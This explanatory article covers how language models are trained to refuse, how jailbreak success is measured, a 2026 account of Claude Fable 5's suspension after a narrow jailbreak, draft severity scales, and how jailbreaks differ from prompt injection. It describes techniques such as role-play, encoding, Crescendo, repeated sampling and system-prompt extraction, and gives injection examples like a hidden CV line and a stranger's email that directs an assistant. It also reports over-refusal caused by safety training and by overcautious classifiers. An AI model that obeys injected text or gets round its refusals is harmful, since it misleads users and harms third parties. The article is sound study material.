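# Jailbreaks of language models: what they are, how they differ from prompt injection, and why training on web text makes them hard to prevent

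## How a language model is trained and made to refuse

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers train to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon or help with a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People began posting jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in November 2022. Developers have trained models to resist them ever since, but attackers keep finding new ones. A common explanation is that models learn harmful material from web text early in training, and that all later training only suppresses it.

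### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

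Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the billions of numbers (the weights) on which those probabilities depend. The training software feeds in passages from a very large corpus, much of it text from the public internet. At each position, it calculates the error, or "loss", as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the passage. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) traces language modelling back to Claude Shannon in 1948, and the neural version to 2003.

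This loss doesn't measure truth, legality or harm. Each token in a scam email counts as much as one in a recipe, and predicting either well lowers the loss, so training rewards imitation of whatever the text contains. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* points out that simply filtering out the bad text can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe inputs.

### One request, three stages

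Suppose someone types a request for a message that will trick a pensioner into giving up a bank password.

A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to be helpful or safe, treats the request as the opening of a document and continues it. The continuation might be another similar request, as in a list of forum posts, or it might be an angry reply, a police warning about fraud, or the scam message itself. It might also be a refusal, since people on the web do refuse things, but the base model does not reliably refuse this kind of request while answering other kinds.

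Next the developer trains the model on example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts, each followed by the answer the developer wants. Usually the developer computes the loss only on the answer, so the model is trained to write answers rather than prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers safety training in many languages, uses this method. For the pensioner request, the example answer is a refusal. After enough such examples, the opening words of a refusal become very probable for similar requests, and the opening words of the scam become improbable.

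A model trained only on refusals learns to refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that five models trained this way refused nearly all harmful prompts within a few training steps. Three of them also refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two did by step 30. Adding helpful answers to the training data partly restored the models' ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. With the best mixtures, models refused 90 to 93% of harmful prompts but still refused 14 to 23% of harmless ones. Developers therefore have to choose how much needless refusal to accept, which limits how strongly they can train a model to refuse.

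In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a rater scores them. The rater may be a person, a model trained on people's preferences, or another language model working from written criteria. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) lists both human preferences and AI feedback as typical of safety training for models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Given the pensioner request, the model might produce three refusals, a lecture that contains half a scam, and one complete scam. The refusals score well, and the training software adjusts the weights to make answers like them more likely and the rest less likely. Unlike the earlier stages, this training acts on the model's own habits, including half-compliant answers that nobody would have thought to write an example about. It still works only by shifting probabilities, and experiments are needed to find out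 whether the model keeps the ability to write the scam.

Olmo 3 is a convenient current example of the whole recipe because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step, direct preference optimisation, between training on example answers and reinforcement learning. This step uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely and those that score below it less likely. Programs check mathematics, code and instruction-following, and a language model grades ordinary chat.

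None of the reinforcement-learning prompts for Olmo 3 falls under a safety heading. The everyday chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct with 7 billion parameters (weights), scored 89.5 on the developers' safety tests after training on example answers, 89.9 after training on preference pairs, and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. Its refusals evidently come from the first two steps, and the last step slightly weakened them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found a related loss in a smaller and older open model, Pythia-1B, which refused less after preference training than after training on example answers. But the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering rose from 65.8 to 70.7 over the same steps. Companies that include harmful requests in the reinforcement learning itself may well see a different pattern.

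### How much of the training concerns safety

For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the figures that Ettinger and colleagues published come to this (the safety counts are sums over the three safety datasets that they list):

| Stage | Amount | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | no such category |
| Midtraining (selected text, mainly for mathematics, code and question answering) | 100 billion tokens | no such category |
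| Extension to long documents | 50 billion tokens | no such category |
| Example answers with reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens, 2.27 million prompts | 89,642 (4%) |
| Example answers without reasoning | 3.4 billion tokens, 2.15 million prompts | 110,295 (5%) |
| Preference pairs | 259,922 pairs | 26,671 (10%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | none |

Olmo 3's two rounds of example answers together contain less than 1% as many tokens as its pretraining data. If the safety examples were as long as the others, they would total about 2 billion tokens, or one for every 3,000 in pretraining. The true share is probably smaller, because the mathematics and code examples include long chains of reasoning. Another open model, SmolLM3, had a similar imbalance. It was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in all later stages, according to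 *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

These ratios suggest that safety training is narrow, but they do not show that it is weak. Wei and colleagues noted that pretraining data is both larger and more diverse than safety data, so a model picks up many abilities that its safety training does not cover. But a token late in training can change behaviour far more than an early one, as happened with the models that learned to refuse almost everything within ten to thirty steps. The gap is also smaller when measured in time, since the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 spent about 47 days in pretraining and its extensions and about 9 in the later stages.

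The stages have also become less distinct than the word "base" implies. Midtraining for Olmo 3 deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. A current base model may therefore have seen a lot of text written as questions and helpful answers.

### One sequence of tokens

A chatbot's input usually comes from several sources. The application's developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before anything the user types. For example, a bank might tell the model to discuss only the customer's accounts. The user's text comes next. If the application can search the web or open files, it also adds whatever it retrieves. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and computes the next token from the whole sequence.

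Special tokens in the sequence mark where each part begins and which role it belongs to. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put descriptions of the available tools in the system prompt, gave tool output its own role, and added new tokens to the vocabulary to mark tool calls. Because these markers are only tokens, the model has to learn a tendency to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to treat a retrieved page as something to read rather than obey. It learns this from examples and scores, just as it learns to refuse. One of the grading instructions used in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning requires the language model that scores an answer to check that the answer gives priority to the system prompt, if there is one. A priority learned this way can fail on inputs unlike those in training.

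### Refusing and blocking

A chatbot can turn down a request in two ways. The model may generate a refusal because that is the text to which it assigns the highest probability. Or a safety classifier, a separate model that reads the user's input, the main model's output or both, may block whatever it classifies as disallowed. The classifier can cut off an answer that the main model would otherwise have given. Wei and colleagues made the same distinction in 2023 between training that changes the model and filters applied afterwards to its inputs and outputs.

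Safety training and classifiers can draw on the same data. WildGuardMix, one of the three safety datasets used to train Olmo 3, contains plain harmful prompts as well as prompts disguised to get past a model's defences. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), the dataset is also used to train and test classifiers that detect harm in prompts and responses. A classifier built on such data could have some of the same gaps as the model it guards. Still, an attacker must get past both with one input, so a jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product. Tests of deployed systems are needed to show how well classifiers work in practice.

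### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a test that yield the disallowed behaviour, as judged by that test's grader. A rate of 60% in one study and 30% in another usually doesn't show that the first jailbreak is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed well-known jailbreak studies in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and found that the rates often measure different things.

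The number of attempts matters most, and much of the success credited to clever jailbreak methods may come from repeated tries. Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The first, which appends a computed string of characters to the request, reportedly succeeded on 31% of requests. The second, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings by which the software picks tokens, reportedly succeeded on 89%. But the first attack got one answer per request, while the second got 392 and kept the best. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then put unaltered harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In a separate study by Chu and colleagues, the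 best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, under a somewhat different grader.

Some of the 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues used are not clearly harmful. One asks for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers a harmless prompt has not failed, but its answer still raises the jailbreak success rate.

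Graders also make mistakes, and these don't always cancel out. Suppose two models each give in to half of all jailbreak attempts, and a grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the grader catches 90% of the successful attempts on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% on the second model and wrongly counts 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The second model then looks safer only because of grading errors. Studies also differ in what they count as a success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whether or not it was accurate, so useless instructions counted the same as working ones.

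A rate is therefore most informative within a single study that keeps the requests, the grader and the number of attempts fixed while changing one thing, such as the model or the training data. One verified success is enough to show that a model can produce some disallowed output.

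## What counts as a jailbreak

After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, some owners exploited flaws in its software to install programs that Apple had not approved, and they called this jailbreaking. Chatbot users borrowed the term, and in late 2022 they began to share "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which told the model to play a character with none of the usual restrictions. Role-play remains a common method. Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide, *Explained*, lists it alongside coded language, unusual spellings, translation, and inputs full of invented examples in which an assistant complies.

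The comparison with phones is loose. Jailbreaking a phone makes a lasting change to its software, whereas a chatbot jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects only the conversation that contains it, so the attacker has to send it again in each new conversation. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also block a known jailbreak for every user at once.

### A policy, a user, an input and a result

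A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, from a user that gets a model to behave in a way the developer's policy prohibits for that user.

The policy matters because the same output may break one developer's rules and not another's. Anthropic's published cybersecurity rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, divide requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), are part of ordinary security work but look much the same when a criminal does them. Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic intends Fable 5's safety classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk requests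 and allow benign ones. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin.

Whether something counts as a jailbreak depends partly on the user, because developers give some people more access than others. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A member of the public who gets an exploit from Fable 5 has jailbroken it, but a partner who gets the same exploit from Mythos 5 to test its own systems has not jailbroken anything.

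For an attack to count as a jailbreak, the input has to come from the user. If the hostile text is in a web page or an email that the model reads on the user's behalf, the attack is a prompt injection. The result also has to be disallowed, and people disagree most about this requirement.

### How published definitions differ

Wei and colleagues defined jailbreaks in 2023 in terms of "restricted behaviours", which developers train a model to refuse. An attacker takes a prompt P that asks for a restricted behaviour and turns it into a modified prompt, P′. The attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. For example, if P is a plain request for a message to trick a pensioner, P′ might be the same request, encoded.

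Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, define a jailbreak without requiring the request to be disguised. If L(x) is the model's output on an input x, and U is the set of unsafe outputs, then a jailbreak is any x for which L(x) is in U. Under this definition, a developer has two separate jobs, deciding which outputs belong in U and preventing the model from producing them. Kim and colleagues chose a deliberately trivial U, every output that contains the word "purple", so that they could study how well defences do the second job without any dispute over the first.

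The formal definition is usable only with a limit on the number of tries or a minimum probability of an unsafe output. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so L(x) is a range of possible outputs, and enough tries at nearly any harmful request will produce an unsafe one.

Companies tend to define jailbreaks by their effect on safeguards. Microsoft, as Kumari reports, defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. Anthropic similarly describes techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, defines jailbreaks by intent instead. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a jailbreak as user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints". Under that definition, a failed attempt is still a jailbreak, which suits a benchmark that measures how many of its attacks succeed.

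These definitions usually cover the same events, but they differ when safeguards block more than the policy prohibits, as Fable 5's do. Someone who gets a harmless request past an overcautious classifier has bypassed a safeguard, which makes it a jailbreak under Microsoft's and Anthropic's definitions. But the model has produced nothing its developer wanted to prevent. Defining jailbreaks by their result seems better here, because otherwise a developer would create more jailbreaks by making its classifiers more cautious.

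### Hard cases

If a model answers a plain harmful request, the definition from Wei and colleagues does not count it as a jailbreak, because nobody modified the prompt, but the formal definition does. Counting it makes more sense, because the user asked for and got something that the policy rules out, and there is no good way to decide how clever a prompt must be to qualify. Researchers should still report plain requests separately, to show how much a disguise adds. MLCommons does this with its Resilience Gap, which measures how much a system's performance drops under jailbreak attack. All 39 models it tested scored worse under attack than on ordinary safety tests.

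If someone asks for cleaning tips and the model suggests a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, the formal definition would count the answer as a jailbreak. But the user wasn't trying to get an unsafe answer, so it is a product defect rather than a jailbreak.

A model may also comply but get the answer wrong. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on the developer's policy. A rule against any help with a weapon covers faulty instructions, since the model tried to help, but a rule against usable detail doesn't cover instructions that would never work. With a scam message or a threat, the text itself is harmful, so accuracy hardly matters. A success rate that counts every on-topic answer therefore measures only how often the model fails to refuse.

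People who collect jailbreaks often prize leaked system prompts. Anthropic treats these leaks as out of scope. It does not try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and it publishes these prompts itself, so getting Claude to reveal one breaks no rule and is not a jailbreak. However, a bank that builds an application on the same model may tell it to keep its instructions secret. Extracting them would then count as a jailbreak, because the customer has got the model to do something the application's developer told it not to do, though the damage may be slight.

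Splitting a harmful task into innocent parts is a jailbreak only if the model gives a disallowed answer. In Crescendo, a jailbreak technique that Microsoft described in 2024, the user starts with harmless questions and moves by small steps until the model produces restricted content. Kumari reports Microsoft's claim that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. If the user instead spreads the parts over separate conversations, gets an acceptable answer to each, and assembles them alone, this is misuse but not a jailbreak. The model has produced nothing disallowed, and no single refusal would have been right given the information available to the model. A classifier that reads a whole conversation might catch Crescendo, but catching the other kind of misuse requires looking across conversations, which is one reason why Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse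 after the event.

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can train its refusals away, a method known as adversarial fine-tuning. The altered model then gives disallowed answers to plain requests. This is the closest thing in AI to jailbreaking a phone, but it falls outside the definition because the attacker has changed the model instead of finding an input that works on it. Retraining can help show what information a model still contains despite its refusals, but it does not show that a user could extract that information through prompts alone.

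### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a small family of requests. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests, though the term rarely means all of them. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, but gives no numerical threshold. Neither definition requires the technique to work on more than one model.

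A jailbreak's breadth matters most when an attacker needs help with several tasks. If an operation has five different steps and a technique works on three quarters of such requests, it has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of working on all five, assuming success on each step is independent of the others. The true chance is probably higher, since a technique that works on one step is more likely to work on similar ones. An attacker whose jailbreak works on only one step has to do the other four some other way.

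If an attacker is stuck on just one step, a narrow jailbreak for that step is still all they need. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous.

Anthropic adds a category below these, the minor jailbreak, which gets a request past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, where the result is very unlikely to be harmful. In its post of 30 June 2026, the company put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then into this category. But if the policy permits the output, a minor jailbreak is better described as a workaround for a false alarm. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about which description fits.

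### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model and relied on safeguards to keep those abilities from the public. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside organisations and its own teams. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though the company thought someone probably would eventually.

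Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The directive had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

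Anthropic objected the same day. It said the supposed jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is work that defenders do every day. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that one narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

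Later tests gave this reply some support. Anthropic reported on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results bear on how much harm the technique could do, but they don't settle whether it was a jailbreak, since a model can break its developer's rules by doing something that other models also do. Anthropic's case on that question is stronger for finding the flaws than for the exploit code, which the company did not mention in its statement of 12 June. The rules it published after the models returned list exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should not assist, and the company states that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. At least one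 output in the Amazon report looks disallowed under those rules, which would make the technique a real but narrow jailbreak with little practical effect. Anthropic calls it a borderline case of routine defensive work. A short demonstration for a minor flaw may well be that, since security staff do write such code to confirm that a flaw is real.

The government still had reason for concern. Within three days of the launch, it knew that outsiders had got past the safeguards on what Anthropic itself presented as the most capable hacking model in existence. A handful of minor flaws were not enough to tell how much further the same technique would go, and Anthropic, Amazon and the government took two weeks to find out. Stopping access while they checked was a defensible precaution, but stopping it only for foreign nationals is harder to defend on security grounds, because an American criminal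 could have used the same prompts. The government probably made that choice because of the legal power available to it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and Anthropic says that the government at first gave it only verbal evidence. The government has not published its technical case, and Amazon has not published the report. Most public information about the prompts and outputs comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that they were harmless. The security expert Katie Moussouris is a partial exception. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, mentions a podcast in which she discussed having reviewed aspects of the report.

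Anthropic maintained that the technique was harmless but trained a new classifier to block it. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) makes clear that this assessment also comes from Anthropic's account. Resilient Cyber says the centre verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not claim this.

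The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Resilient Cyber reports that using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks triggered the classifiers. When they block a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 was among the models that could reproduce the Amazon findings, a user blocked by the new classifier might still get the same answer from the older model.

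The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

### Two scales for severity

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Software security has long had one for flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates them from 0 to 10. In early July Anthropic published a draft equivalent, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

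An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone who has the technique can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. If the gain over existing tools is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which Anthropic allows assessors to raise but not lower. They might raise it for a narrow technique that revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or for one the developer couldn't block quickly.

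The draft separates skill in cyberattacks from skill with language models, which are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps experts in cyberattacks or only novices, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the technique requires. A jailbreak might therefore be hard to use and still produce output that helps an expert.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum groups gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and discovery as likelihood, then combines them into a rating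 from low to critical. The two designs are very similar:

| What the assessor scores | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0, as described by Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | 0 ends the scoring; 4 means expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0 means no improvement on existing models or tools; 3 means abilities close to those of a model without safeguards |
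| Breadth | 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability; higher for more targets, tasks or types of attack | 0 for a single action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of use | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if a knowledgeable person must steer it; 3 if a novice can use it with little effort |
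| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; full marks if it is already public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |

The Forum's top score for breadth is easier to reach than FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak. A technique that reliably got a model to write malware and find vulnerabilities, but failed on everything else, could earn the top score of 3 and still fall well short of the three quarters of harmful requests in the domain that FAR.AI requires.

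On both scales, the score for capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Forum's baseline moves in the same way, although the Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean developers should ignore the jailbreak, only that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it.

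A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But the baseline includes other companies' models, so if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower severity scores. Each developer could then use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own, and overall protection could fall without any jailbreak ever scoring highly.

The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Anthropic maintains that other models could do everything in the Amazon report. If so, the technique provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. That rating may be right, but because it favours Anthropic, there is reason to want someone other than the developer to do the scoring. Resilient Cyber makes this point about any framework that companies maintain for judging their own models, and would prefer an independent security body to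 run it.

The newsletter also criticizes the four axes for leaving out where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Software security had the same problem with CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws. According to the newsletter, the US cybersecurity agency has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal repairs with a method that also weighs circumstances, because a severity score alone doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak score will probably need similar additions before a company can use it to decide how urgently to act.

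Both scales also cover only cyberattacks. Anthropic lists fraud and scams that involve no malware as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. A jailbreak that reliably got a model to write messages that trick pensioners into revealing their bank passwords would therefore probably get no rating on either scale, however many criminals used it.

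## How jailbreaks differ from prompt injection

A jailbreak gets a model to break its developer's rules about what it may produce or do, while a prompt injection gets an application to follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. The two harm different people, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other. People often confuse them because both consist of text and a single piece of text can do both.

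### The name and the comparison with SQL

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of a trick that worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He told the model to translate some text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that order and output a phrase he had chosen. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

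On 12 September the software developer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection. His collected posts, *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), describe an early public case in which a recruitment startup's Twitter bot used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting whatever a visitor types, such as a username, into a prewritten line of SQL. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the table of users, the database runs that command. GPT-3 applications had the same flaw, because developers built each prompt by pasting the user's text after their own instructions.

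Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, he thought this kind of fix was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

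The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that the comparison leads experienced security staff to expect a complete fix. A database already handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query can enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token from everything before it. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model processes the request and the hidden line in the same calculation.

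David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model. He therefore recommends limiting what a tricked model can do, and not using one where the remaining risk is too high.

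His claim that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data is a little too strong, though his practical advice holds either way. Training does make a model more likely to follow some parts of its input than others, but this is only a tendency, whereas a parameterised query works the same way whatever the visitor types.

### Four cases with one email assistant

Willison distinguished the two attacks in March 2024, after seeing people use "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definition, prompt injection requires someone to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Jailbreaking is an attempt to defeat the safety rules built into the model itself.

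Suppose Anna has an assistant that can search, read and send her email. To distinguish a jailbreak from a prompt injection, we can ask whether the instruction comes from someone entitled to direct the assistant, and whether the developer's policy prohibits the behaviour no matter who asks for it.

| | Behaviour that the policy allows | Behaviour that the policy prohibits for everyone |
|---|---|---|
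| **Anna gives the instruction** | Ordinary use: forward the latest sales figures to a colleague | Jailbreak: write a message to trick a pensioner, after Anna disguises the request |
| **A stranger's email contains the instruction** | Prompt injection: forward the latest sales figures to the stranger | Prompt injection carrying a jailbreak: send the scam message from Anna's account, after the stranger disguises the request |

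Ordinary use involves no attacker, no victim and no broken rule.

In the jailbreak, Anna is the attacker. She wants a message that will get a pensioner to reveal a bank password, and she disguises her request so that the assistant will write the message. The pensioner is the victim, and the assistant breaks the developer's ban on helping with fraud. Anna is the assistant's rightful user, so it is clear who gave the instruction.

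In the plain prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger who sends Anna an email containing an instruction to find the latest sales figures and send them to the stranger. When Anna asks her assistant to summarize her inbox, it follows the instruction. The victims are Anna and her employer. The attack breaks the rule that strangers may not direct Anna's assistant, but the output breaks no content rule, because forwarding sales figures is a normal part of the assistant's job.

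In the last case, the stranger's email gets the assistant to write the scam and send it to a pensioner from Anna's account. The pensioner may lose money, and Anna may get the blame. This breaks both the ban on fraud and the rule about who directs the assistant. The attack counts as a prompt injection that uses a jailbreak's methods to get past the model's refusals.

Both injections in the table are indirect, meaning the attacker puts the text in something the model reads for another person. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, as people did with the recruitment bot. Users are entitled to ask an application for some things but not to replace its developer's instructions, so the answer to the table's question about entitlement can depend on what the user tries to do.

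The two terms overlap most in direct injection. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt. Willison's example is ChatGPT's image generator in 2023, which had written restrictions on what images it should make. If a user types something that overrides such a rule, the attack is a prompt injection because untrusted text has displaced trusted instructions, and it is also a jailbreak because the model has done something its developer prohibits. Making a translation tool talk like a pirate is an injection but hardly a jailbreak.

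An injection can even happen by accident. In 2024, someone asked a tool that answers questions about the documentation for Willison's software about the meaning of life. The tool searched the documentation for relevant passages and added them to the prompt. One passage contained an example that asked a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the model treated it as an instruction.

Willison considered prompt injection far more serious than jailbreaking. He wrote in 2024 that the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and that he knew of no real crime that had depended on one, but an assistant compromised by prompt injection could leak whatever its owner could read. The gap has probably narrowed since then, because models have become much better at work such as finding software flaws, and in June 2026 the US government restricted two of them over a jailbreak. But he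 is still right that the damage from injection depends on what the application can reach and do, and companies keep giving their assistants more access.

### Rival classifications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), groups attacks on generative AI by whether they make a system unavailable, corrupt its behaviour, expose private information or misuse the system. A further group covers attacks on the supply chain. The index has separate entries for prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, but none for jailbreaks.

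Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under unavailability, corrupted behaviour, privacy and misuse, and indirect prompt injection under all of these except misuse. Anna's jailbreak would presumably count as misuse, where prompt injection is the only entry. The stranger's plain injection would count as an indirect attack on privacy. The email that carries a jailbreak is harder to place, because it gets prohibited content indirectly. An earlier edition of their report treated jailbreaking as part of direct prompt injection. Willison called this a misclassification in a January 2024 note, collected in *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026).

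NIST's arrangement is useful for assessing risk. A hospital worried about patient records can look under the privacy heading for the kinds of attack that might expose them. The arrangement is less useful for choosing a defence, because one entry covers both a user who wants a scam message and a user who overrides an application's instructions.

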